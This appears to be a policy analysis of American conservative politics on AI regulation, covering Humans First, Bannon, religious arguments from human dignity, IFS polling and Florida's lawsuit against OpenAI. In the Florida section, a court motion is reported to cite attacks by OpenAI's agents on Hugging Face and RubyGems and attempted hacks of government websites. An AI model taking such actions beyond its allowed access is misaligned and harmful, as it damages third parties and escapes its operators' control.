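Humans First is a campaign group that people in the AI safety movement started and then handed to conservatives. Allen had summed up his views as "humans first" since about May 2025. That year he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, and they began discussing a popular movement. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the group in California in January 2026, and the center lent it money to get started.

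Humans First opened in March as a nonpartisan organization with a left and a right wing. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes a meeting that month in a New York church hall, where Allen represented the right and one of the organizers came from the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. A month later, Humans First announced that it was an organization of "grassroots conservatives", with Amy Kremer as its chair. The left wing began setting up on its own, and Allen, who had wanted to keep both sides together, quit.

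Kremer was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009. She later founded Women for Trump and helped organize the Washington rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, but she took no part in the riot. Transformer reports that Brendan Steinhauser, another Tea Party veteran who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended her because she could draw crowds. Her record also makes it hard for Trump's supporters to dismiss her as a liberal. She told the Examiner that stories of chatbots manipulating children drew her to the issue, and she has since said that AI "could wipe us off the face of the planet".

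Her critics call the group "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign backed by rich donors. The Center for AI Safety had received more than $10.5 million by early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. The foundation, which is also Transformer's main funder, is financed largely by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic and supports effective altruism. Schachtel's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier, presents Allen's recruitment as the cleverest part of the operation. Sacks called Humans First "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". Kremer says Moskovitz stopped giving to the center several years ago and that she has taken no money from him. She has not yet repaid the center's loan and declined to tell Transformer its size.

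The critics are right about where Humans First came from, but that doesn't make its conservatives insincere. Even Schachtel allows that their skepticism "might be fairly perceived as genuine", and Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's 2023 book against transhumanism well before the group existed. Still, the group's history complicates its use as evidence against the forecasters of 2023 and 2024, because some people who feared that AI safety would become a left-wing cause recruited a Trump loyalist to prevent it. If they succeed, the forecast may have failed partly because people acted on it.

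The group's protests are weaker evidence of conservative feeling than they look. In June 2026, Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* reported plans for rallies in at least 13 places on July 18. There were far more on the day, 142 in 42 states, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer found more than 30 protesters of mixed politics, most of whom knew little about Humans First except its name. The local organizer had not heard of Kremer's part in the January 6 rally until journalists asked about it. In Charles Town, West Virginia, an observer from the Lexington Institute, a think tank, counted at most 15 people, one of them wearing a Democratic candidate's T-shirt (*On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*). These protesters were mostly angry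 about a nearby data center and did not need conservative broadcasters to prompt them.

In October the group published an "America First AI Policy". It includes export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Bannon and Musk had already feuded over visas for foreign engineers, so the platform should appeal to the populist right. It may also make cooperation with Democrats harder, because it ties AI to immigration, on which the parties sorted long ago.

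### The letter to Trump and the postponed order

On May 15, 2026, Humans First sent Trump a letter asking him to order mandatory testing of powerful AI models and to require government approval before companies release them. More than 60 people signed, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reported that about three dozen of the signers were church leaders. The letter compared AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. It warned that models could soon help people design biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure.

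The letter's demand was about catastrophic risk, but the signatories added the populist complaint that "unelected elites" should not be free to experiment on the public. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level" (*60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). In the same article, Axios reported that even the officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval.

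The White House had considered a measure close to the one requested in the letter. Officials were alarmed by Anthropic's model Mythos, which was so good at finding ways into computer systems that the company had restricted access to it. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed that officials were studying an order that would let the government block unsafe models, according to the Miami Herald. He suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him.

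The order due to be signed on May 21 was much milder. Companies could choose to give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had signaled support. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. He then called Trump to object, as did Musk and Zuckerberg. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system in practice and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. He reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted" (Tech Policy Press, *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*).

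Trump called off the ceremony a few hours before it was to begin, while some of the invited executives were still traveling to Washington. He said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press).

On June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical order, though it cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order also ruled out the letter's main request, stating that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement" for new models, according to UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*. Kremer still claimed it as a win. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still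 asking the administration to publish its review procedure.

Bannon's side had lost the argument over government approval before Sacks's phone calls, since the order was already voluntary. The calls changed the timing and length of the review. They also divided the industry, with Anthropic and OpenAI on one side and Musk and Zuckerberg on the other, so the episode was not simply a contest between populists and technology companies.

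### How the message reaches voters and Senate offices

Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians for "social proof" of what to think, which is a good informal description of elite cues. Trump signals to his supporters that technology executives are the good guys by being friendly with them, while Republicans such as Blackburn and Greene tell those supporters to be suspicious. Broadcasters pass on both messages. In January 2026, for instance, Bannon interviewed the reporter Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell about the coalitions competing for the president's attention on AI (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). His listeners learned that the accelerationists were one faction in the White House and that three others opposed them.

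In September the argument also reached Fox News Radio. In *Nonprofit Wants Guardrails and a 'Humans First' Approach to A.I*, Toldi (2026) introduced a program on the case for guardrails and noted that Trump disagreed with the people warning about AI. A listener heard two conflicting Republican cues in a few minutes. In Levendusky's experiment, people who saw a Congress with overlapping parties behaved much like those who received no cue. If that holds here, Bannon may do more to keep Trump's position from becoming the party's than to turn Republicans against AI. The opinions of Bannon's audience are weak evidence of his effect, because people who already distrust Silicon Valley are more likely to listen to him.

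Bannon's influence on politicians is easier to trace. In the best example, Blackburn withdrew from her compromise with Cruz in June 2025 after Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage. That night Bannon told the Wall Street Journal that "tech bros" could not go without regulation for a decade, although the compromise had already cut the period to five years. In her withdrawal statement, Blackburn named "conservatives" among the people technology companies exploit, repeating one of the populists' own grievances.

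Bannon was well placed to influence Blackburn. She was about to run for governor and would need conservative primary voters, and he could tell a large audience of them that she had given in to Big Tech. He also had to persuade only one senator, whose name was on the deal. But many Republican governors had objected too, and Blackburn had opposed the moratorium before she compromised. Bannon probably gave her another reason to return to a position she had held a few days earlier, but nothing suggests that he could have persuaded Cruz to change his.

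### Whether Trump's decisions make the dissent irrelevant

Skeptics of the populists' influence can reply that they lose whenever Trump decides against them. The record is more mixed than that.

| Decision | Who made it | Result for the populists |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, July 2025 | Senate | Won, although Trump had approved of the compromise |
| Preemption in the defense bill, late 2025 | Congress | Won |
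| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Trump | Lost |
| Order on testing frontier models, June 2026 | Trump | Lost on compulsory approval, gained voluntary reviews |

The populist broadcasters and activists have won when the outcome depended on Congress passing something, where they also had nearly every Democrat on their side. They have lost when Trump could act alone. They have no votes to offer in the White House, and Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg can call him directly.

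Trump sometimes makes concessions to his base. The White House revised an executive order in 2025 after his base complained, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, which summarizes a Washington Post report. His administration also became stricter after the June order. It turned to export controls within ten days, according to CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor*, and told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, according to Kerry (2026), *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*. The government cited national security, so these measures are poor evidence that Bannon or Kremer had persuaded anyone.

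The populists also limit their own influence by avoiding criticism of Trump. "It's really not about President Trump," Kremer said of her campaign, blaming lawmakers instead. This keeps her credible with his supporters, but it also means he loses little by siding with the industry. Bannon has been more willing to say that Trump is wrong. From January 2027, with Democrats running both chambers, Bannon and his allies will need fewer Republicans to block another moratorium. To make testing compulsory over Trump's veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, including far more Republicans than the handful who broke with him in 2025.

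## Religious conservatives on human dignity and machine intelligence

About three dozen church leaders signed the May 2026 letter asking Trump to require government approval of powerful AI models. By then, religious conservatives had been writing about AI for seven years. The ethics commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles in 2019, and more than 70 faith leaders signed it, according to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026). Neither party had a clear position on AI then, so party cues probably don't explain why these leaders took up the subject. They started from a belief about what human beings are, which supports some kinds of regulation much better than others.

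### The argument from human dignity

Southern Baptists, other evangelicals and Catholics put the argument in different words, but it has the same three premises.

1. God gives every human being a worth that no machine can have.
2. Technology that imitates or replaces people in work, love or worship injures them.
3. Government may therefore restrain that technology.

The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, a resolution from June 2023, states that human value comes from being made in God's image and is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society". This distinction matters because AI keeps improving at what people do. If people were valuable because they can reason, a machine that reasoned better might be worth more than they are. Because the resolution denies that worth depends on ability, it can accept that machines will surpass people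 at some tasks, and it does. Someone who thinks worth depends on consciousness would reject this premise and might leave open whether a future machine could have the same worth.

Pope Leo XIV takes a similar view in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his first encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching. He adds that AI systems have no body or conscience and feel no joy or pain.

Leo distinguishes several meanings of "dignity." Everyone has ontological dignity simply by existing, and nobody can lose it. Existential dignity is a person's own sense of worth, which can grow or shrink, and it is the only one of the two that a machine can damage. This is his answer to the apparent contradiction between the first premise, that nothing can reduce a person's worth, and the second, that a chatbot can injure it.

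Senator Hawley argued in a September 2025 speech that God gave Adam and Eve purposeful work, and that a man with no work can't support a family or be independent, so he isn't free. Pope Leo writes that simulated words of affection build only the appearance of a relationship. He worries more that people will gradually stop wanting real relationships than that they will mistake a chatbot for a person. If he is right, a law requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human wouldn't prevent most of the harm.

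Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), drafted by Southern Baptist leaders, tells ministers never to let AI replace counseling, personal discipleship or mentoring. It is addressed to churches and contains no requests to lawmakers.

The third premise is the least developed. The 2023 resolution asks government leaders, among others, to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with great care, but it does not name a law. A Republican who wanted a single, light national standard could have voted for it. Leo is more specific, calling for strong legal frameworks, independent oversight and sometimes a slower pace of adoption.

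Leo also gives conservatives who distrust government a reason to accept regulation. Under the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, higher authorities should not take over what families and local communities can do for themselves. Conservatives usually apply this principle against the state. Leo argues that large technology companies are the highest authority in digital life, where they set the conditions of everyday life without consulting anyone. By that reasoning, a state that restrained the companies would be protecting families from a higher authority, though subsidiarity would also limit how much the state could take over.

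### Why transhumanism alarms them

Many of these writers see transhumanism as a rival religion within the AI industry, whose followers hope to use technology to overcome even aging and death. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* describes the encyclical as part of a recent trend of warnings about transhumanism. Leo objects to the idea of the human being as something to perfect or surpass. He argues that accepting this idea makes it easier to regard some lives as less useful or less worthy, and to ask the weakest to make sacrifices for progress.

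Hawley turned this into an argument about democracy. He quoted Julian Huxley, the British biologist and eugenicist who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley focused on the phrase "a few of us". He said transhumanists want to overcome common limits and common lives, which means replacing common people. In his view, their future has no place for a farmer or construction worker who makes his living with his body. He predicted a caste system in which genetically modified people rule over everyone else.

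Transhumanism is only loosely connected to ordinary AI products. A company can sell software that drafts contracts even if nobody there has transhumanist goals such as living forever. Hawley anticipated this objection by saying that AI fulfills transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". But if their beliefs don't matter, he is left with his complaint about lost jobs and concentrated power, which doesn't depend on transhumanism.

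### The 2025 National Conservatism Conference

Hawley was speaking at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a gathering of politicians and writers on the nationalist right. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute opened the conference on September 2, 2025. The Federalist's *How To Stop MAGA From Getting Corrupted By Its Own Success* (2025), adapted from her speech, calls transhumanism "an existential threat to human dignity" and traces it to the serpent's promise in Genesis that Adam and Eve would be "as gods". Bovard also linked transhumanism to eugenics, warning that people would use the technology to eliminate children with Down syndrome.

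Her position on AI itself was much milder. She praised the administration's policy, welcomed AI in health care and transportation, and told conservatives not to "cower in a Luddite crouch". She wanted the technology founders to stay in Trump's coalition as long as they didn't lead it. The only limits she proposed on AI companies were protections against surveillance, so a delegate could have agreed with everything she said and still supported the moratorium on state laws.

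Speaking two days later, Hawley asked for more. He wanted technical standards to protect children, and he wanted people to own their data and companies to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. He also said the government should inspect "all of these frontier AI systems", and he introduced his evaluation bill later that month. He argued that the public should know what the "tech titans" plan to build, but did not say that the systems might escape anyone's control.

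Other speakers were angrier. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, called AI developers "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith", according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. Hours later, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers, and Miller confronted him, saying that the AI industry shared almost no beliefs with national conservatism. Miller also went on LessWrong, the AI risk forum, to defend his talk, so his religious language is weak evidence of what churchgoers concluded on their own.

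A panel on technology and the family was calmer. One panelist, Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, called the bright future he hoped for "fragile". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies drew on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who described market forces that treat people as instruments and a society that mobilizes to protect itself. Toscano urged the administration to bring both sides into government and let them negotiate. UnHerd (2025) found fairly broad agreement among the panelists on protecting children, including by limiting minors' access to addictive AI companions.

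Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, who wrote the WORLD account, distinguished condemning an ideology, as Hawley did, or a business model, as the children's AI entrepreneur Tim Estes did, from condemning the technology. Many of the speakers who denounced transhumanism were not asking anyone to stop building AI.

The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia* replies that the speakers picked the wrong enemy, because transhumanism is a fringe hobby of a few rich men and Trump's voters care about immigration and "wokeness". It argues that if robots picked fruit and AI did the programming now assigned to foreign workers on visas, employers would have less reason to demand migrants. It concludes that limits on automation would help the lobbies that want cheap foreign labor, as well as left-wing unions and China.

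The article gives no polling for its claim about Trump's voters, but its point about migrants is a serious one for the populist right, which wants both less immigration and less automation. Its writer also accepts "some basic regulations" against one catastrophic risk, a machine takeover like the one in the *Terminator* films, but rejects the limits on automation that Hawley cares about more.

### What church leaders have asked for

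Some church leaders have tried to influence Trump by praising him. On May 21, 2025, evangelicals led by Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent him a letter that called him "the AI President" and said divine Providence had raised him to office. TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* notes that Rodriguez spoke at Trump's first inauguration and that Moore sat on his evangelical board during the 2016 campaign. The full text, Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), says that America must win the AI race and that the signers don't want AI to slow down. However, it says the country should build tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

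The letter's signers asked Trump for an advisory council that included people of faith. They did not ask for testing, licensing or a ban, and did not say what should happen if a company built such a machine anyway. They included the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. But any Christian leader could add a name online, and one signer is a retired English vicar, so the number of signatures means little. The institute that hosts the letter also campaigns to ban superintelligence.

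A month later, on June 23, 2025, faith leaders took a position on a bill when the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group on technology ethics, wrote to congressional leaders against the moratorium. The National Association of Evangelicals explained in *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* that it had joined them because both federal and state governments have a part in protecting people from AI. Faith leaders wrote again that November, when Republicans tried to put preemption into the defense bill. These letters are better evidence of independence from the party than the letter to Trump, because the signers opposed something the administration wanted.

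American conservatives were divided over Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* when he presented it in May 2026. In *Pope Leo's Message in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, Richards (2026) welcomed its claim that technology is neither inherently evil nor neutral. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026), the consultant Devan Patel found common ground between Leo and the populist right on transhumanism, children and meaningful work, but admitted that Leo's views on military AI and concentrated wealth fit badly with Trump's policies.

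Conservatives who admire the encyclical have to ignore much of it. Leo wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to free it from a race for commercial or geopolitical dominance, but the evangelicals had told Trump that there was no alternative to winning that race. Leo also writes that algorithms and data are among the goods meant for everyone, and that private companies should not have sole ownership of data. Some conservatives had dismissed the document as too suspicious of free markets, an evangelical writer reported in Christian Daily's *Read this before being tempted to dismiss the Pope's AI warning*.

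Vice President Vance, a Catholic, avoided a dispute with Pope Leo over his new encyclical. Scanlon (2026), in *Vance says Pope Leo's new encyclical 'sounds very profound'*, reported that Vance praised it after reading "bits and pieces". His praise did not commit him to any change in policy, though he had said a year earlier that the American government was "not equipped" to lead morally on AI and that the Church was.

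### The Institute for Family Studies

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a research group concerned with marriage and children, has tried to turn the religious argument into federal policy. Toscano, who runs its technology program, told Mitchell that he wanted a federal interagency working group on technology and the family. He also proposed a council where religious Americans could talk with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that religious communities have spent centuries on moral questions that Silicon Valley is not equipped to answer. Neither the working group nor the council would by itself restrict a company.

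The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) is better known for its polls, which the survey firm YouGov conducts. On June 18, 2025, IFS polled 763 people who had voted in 2024 on whether they favored an act of Congress that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (IFS, 2025) reports that 55 percent were opposed, 18 percent in favor and 27 percent unsure. Among Trump voters, opposition exceeded support by more than 20 percentage points.

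The question is short and clear, but it leaves out the arguments for the moratorium, such as competition with China or the cost of following fifty sets of rules. It also describes the House's outright ban, which the Senate had by then turned into a condition on broadband money. In November 2025 the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) asked about preemption again, this time as an addition to "a military spending bill", and *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports a similar margin. Some respondents may have objected more to putting an unrelated measure in a military bill than to preemption itself.

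On May 7, 2026, the Institute for Family Studies polled 1,000 Americans about testing AI models before release, a proposal the White House was then considering. Its report, *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, found that 82 percent of voters supported the proposal and 4 percent opposed it. Support was 90 percent among Trump voters and 79 percent among Kamala Harris voters.

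The 11-point difference may partly reflect an elite cue, since the question attributed the idea to Trump's White House. IFS expected this. Trump and Harris voters gave about equal support on another question, which asked about testing for particular purposes and didn't mention the White House. Among all voters, 88 percent wanted tests for national security and 87 percent wanted tests for effects on children and families. The White House label therefore doesn't explain the high support, but the lack of any stated drawback might, because few people will tell a pollster that they oppose safety.

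IFS also campaigns on the issue. Its scholars criticized the moratorium before IFS polled voters about it, and IFS was among the organizations behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) traces the declaration to a private meeting of about 90 people, including church leaders and union representatives, in New Orleans in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute organized the meeting, and in July 2026 it reported a $550,000 grant to IFS for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" (Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026)). IFS's campaigning and funding are reasons to read the poll questions closely and to be wary of the conclusions it draws, though they don't make YouGov's figures wrong.

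### From companion chatbots to superintelligence

The dignity argument applies most directly to AI companions, because a companion imitates a friend or lover and may replace one. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, Toscano discussed why a chatbot's "infinite patience" can harm children's growth. The case is weaker for adults, because government would need a reason to override their choices, and Leo concedes that simulated friendship can be "at times genuinely helpful".

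The three premises give no reason to object to a model that can help someone design a biological weapon but never poses as a person or takes anyone's job. To support testing frontier models for this ability, a religious conservative has to add that government should protect people from mass death, which most atheists also believe. The religious argument implies that each death matters enormously, but it gives no special reason to look for this danger.

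IFS tries to connect the two by asking that government tests also cover harm to families. This could bring religious voters into a coalition for testing, but it could also make the tests harder to run, because checking whether a model gives instructions for a weapon is much easier than measuring its effect on family life before anyone has used it.

Superintelligence divides religious conservatives further. The evangelical letter objects to smarter-than-human machines "that nobody knows how to control", so its signers might accept one that people could control. Leo writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He is answering transhumanists there, but a Catholic could reasonably apply his words to a superintelligence that was perfectly safe and left people with nothing to do. Unlike an objection based on catastrophic risk, this one would still apply if researchers solved the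 control problem.

Southern Baptist teaching also contains a reason for calm. The 2023 resolution states that God will bring the world to its end "in His own time", and that no technology can usurp his power. The Brentwood statement adds that nothing anyone creates will surprise God. A believer could conclude that AI can't cause human extinction, though neither document says so. The same believer may still fear a disaster that kills millions.

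### Religious conservatives who welcome AI

Some conservatives use religion to argue for building AI faster. According to *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?* (2026), some on the tech right believe that building AI quickly is the best way to serve God. The investor Peter Thiel reportedly suggested in lectures in Rome that the Antichrist would probably be a Luddite who wants to stop progress. On that view, a campaign to halt superintelligence would itself be the spiritual danger. *‘The Grand Humbling’*, published in Letters from Leo, a newsletter sympathetic to the pope, lists the Catholic broadcaster Raymond Arroyo among the encyclical's critics, along with David Sacks and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum.

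Most Protestant pastors seem to be neither campaigning against AI nor adopting it quickly. In a 2026 Lifeway Research survey reported by The Baptist Paper, 10 percent of them used AI regularly and 32 percent were experimenting with it. Another 18 percent were waiting for better examples, 18 percent were deliberately avoiding it and 20 percent were ignoring it. Among churchgoers, 61 percent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. That question was about their faith, so it doesn't show how many want Congress to regulate AI companies.

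## States' rights or AI regulation: Republican governors and attorneys general

Unlike church leaders, governors and attorneys general can limit AI directly, by signing laws and suing companies. In 2025, seventeen Republican governors asked Congress not to impose the moratorium on state AI laws, and a number of Republican attorneys general joined Democrats in similar appeals.

An official could sign such a letter because they believe states should make their own decisions or because they want AI regulated. What signers do in their own states helps distinguish the two motives. A governor who opposes preemption but never backs an AI law is probably defending the state's authority. A governor who fights the legislature for an AI bill, or an attorney general who sues an AI company, wants AI regulated.

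The test is imperfect because a legislature can block a governor's bills, and politicians can support some AI laws without political risk. For example, hardly anyone will oppose longer prison sentences for people who make sexual images of children with AI, and such a law requires nothing of the companies that build the models. Support for a law that puts duties on those companies, against their wishes or the president's, is much better evidence.

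### The attorneys general's letters

In May 2025, 40 attorneys general asked Congress to reject the House's moratorium, according to StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium*. When Republicans tried to put preemption into the defense bill, 36 attorneys general sent another letter on November 25. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) quotes their warnings about scams, "delusional generative AI outputs" and AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways".

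The November letter supports both positions. Its signers argued that states can respond to new dangers quickly, which is an argument about who should decide. But they also urged Congress to work with the states on federal regulation, which they would have no reason to do if they only wanted Washington to stay out. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban* lists state laws they defended on explicit deepfakes, deception of voters and consumers, rent-setting algorithms, spam calls and other subjects, none of which concerns catastrophic risk.

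The association calls the coalition bipartisan, which is true, but the two parties did not join it at anything like the same rate. Eleven of the signers were Republicans, from Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, Ohio, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah. Republicans held 28 of the 50 state offices at the time, so about 39 percent of them signed. Of the 22 Democrats, 21 signed, or 95 percent, and only Colorado's did not. (The other four signatures came from the District of Columbia and three territories. A second list, from the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), has Nebraska's postal code where the press release names Nevada, which would raise the Republican count to twelve.)

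A difference of 56 percentage points is large for an issue on which the parties had supposedly not sorted. Still, a Republican who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter but wanted to avoid a quarrel with the president.

The attorneys general of Utah and New Hampshire helped lead the effort, while those of Texas and Florida, the two largest Republican-led states, did not sign the letter. Whether an attorney general signed is a poor guide to their view of the industry. Ken Paxton of Texas campaigned on taking on Big Tech, as IFS noted in June 2026, and James Uthmeier of Florida sued OpenAI six months after the letter.

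Child safety draws more signatures from attorneys general than preemption does. In November 2026 the association announced that 45 state and territory attorneys general had pressed Congress to protect children online. The group must have included many Republicans, because there are too few Democratic and territorial attorneys general to reach 45. Protecting children online is a broader subject than AI, however.

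### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Uthmeier filed his suit on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. It names five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing its risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The complaint cites the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot. It also alleges that the man accused of an April 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University had used ChatGPT. Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting before he sued.

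The suit has ten counts, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, and they rest on several legal theories:

- **Deceptive and unfair trade practices.** Florida law forbids businesses to mislead customers, and the state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.
- **Negligence and gross negligence.** The company allegedly failed to take the care it owed its users.
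- **Strict liability.** Florida treats ChatGPT as a defective product, so it would not have to prove fault.
- **Public nuisance.** This theory covers conduct that harms the public at large.
- **Fraudulent misrepresentation.** Florida brings this claim against OpenAI but not against Altman.

Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, a court order changing OpenAI's conduct, and disgorgement, which means giving up money earned through wrongdoing (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). The suit's legal theories all predate chatbots. Such a suit might have survived the House's 2025 moratorium, which exempted general laws. An attorney general can therefore sue an AI company without taking a position on the states' right to pass AI laws.

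OpenAI moved the case to federal court. Breckenridge (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, that Florida wanted it back in state court, and a federal judge returned it in September. *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) gives part of the judge's reasoning, that the case did not meet the test for "complete preemption," in which a federal law displaces state law so thoroughly that a state claim becomes a federal one. Few federal laws do this. The ruling did not decide whether Florida is right, and OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

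On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order he wants would require OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. It would also bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. As evidence, the motion cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, another on the coding service RubyGems, and attempted hacks of US government websites.

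The demand about new models goes well beyond the June complaint's focus on children and violence, and would cover catastrophic risk. It also fits the lawsuit least well. Courts usually order a company that deceives its customers to stop deceiving them, and having a county judge supervise how OpenAI trains its models would go much further. Uthmeier replies in the motion that the defendants have themselves endorsed restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But an executive can want the whole industry to slow down without agreeing that his own company should stop while its competitors continue. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as under deliberation, with the September motion as the latest step.

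### DeSantis, Cox and Sanders

Uthmeier owes his position to Governor Ron DeSantis, who has opposed preemption more persistently than any other Republican governor. In November 2025 DeSantis compared blocking state AI laws to the mask mandates of the coronavirus pandemic, according to the Daily Herald's *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*. He added that freedom can also suffer when "massive companies" hold too much power over society. DeSantis therefore objected to both government overreach and corporate power in the same speech.

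DeSantis has also argued that only Congress could preempt state AI laws nationwide (Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*). This argument concerns the limits of presidential power, and someone with no interest in regulating AI could make it. In June 2026 he called preemption "bad policy" and "even worse politics", which suggests he saw an electoral advantage in resisting it.

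His record at home shows that he wants regulation as well. *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026) describes a bill he backed. It would have barred companion chatbots from talking to minors without a parent's consent and required them to remind users that they aren't human. A company that broke the rules would have had 45 days to fix the problem before it could face fines of $50,000. The bill exempted teaching tools and software used mainly by businesses or theme parks.

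The Florida Senate passed the bill in March 2026, but the Republican House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to bring it up. DeSantis added it to a special session in April, where the Senate approved it again, 37 to 1 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). The House rejected it again.

Perez said AI regulation belonged to the federal government, and the Trump administration had contacted him to discourage the AI bill. But he had opposed most of DeSantis's ideas, and Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026) shows that the House turned down the governor's vaccine bill in the same session. Perez may have wanted to block the AI bill anyway, and the White House may have given him a respectable reason to do it.

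DeSantis had more success with data centers. On May 7 he signed a law meant to keep their electricity costs off other customers' bills (Turner, *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*, 2026). Local governments keep their authority over where the centers may go, and Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484* also lets water authorities refuse permits to large ones in some circumstances. The bill passed the Senate 31 to 6 and the House 92 to 16 (The Capitolist, *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users*, 2026), so the House was willing to regulate data centers even though it would not vote on chatbots.

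Preemption has divided even Trump's allies in Florida. Representative Byron Donalds, whom Trump wanted as the next governor, received $5 million from a pro-AI super PAC in March 2026. Around the start of June, he argued that states can't wait for Congress to act, according to Latin Times' *Trump Says He Would Endorse Florida Congressman Byron Donalds*. "It's so difficult getting good policy through that place," he said of Congress. His complaint about Congress's speed didn't commit him to any particular AI law.

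Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, made a more direct case for regulation when he opposed preemption in November 2025. He wrote that the country had already let social media companies "destroy our children's mental health" and should not repeat the mistake. He signed House Bill 276 in March 2026 (LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026)). The law covers fake intimate images and standards for digital provenance, or information about where content came from (LegiList's *HB 276* (2026)).

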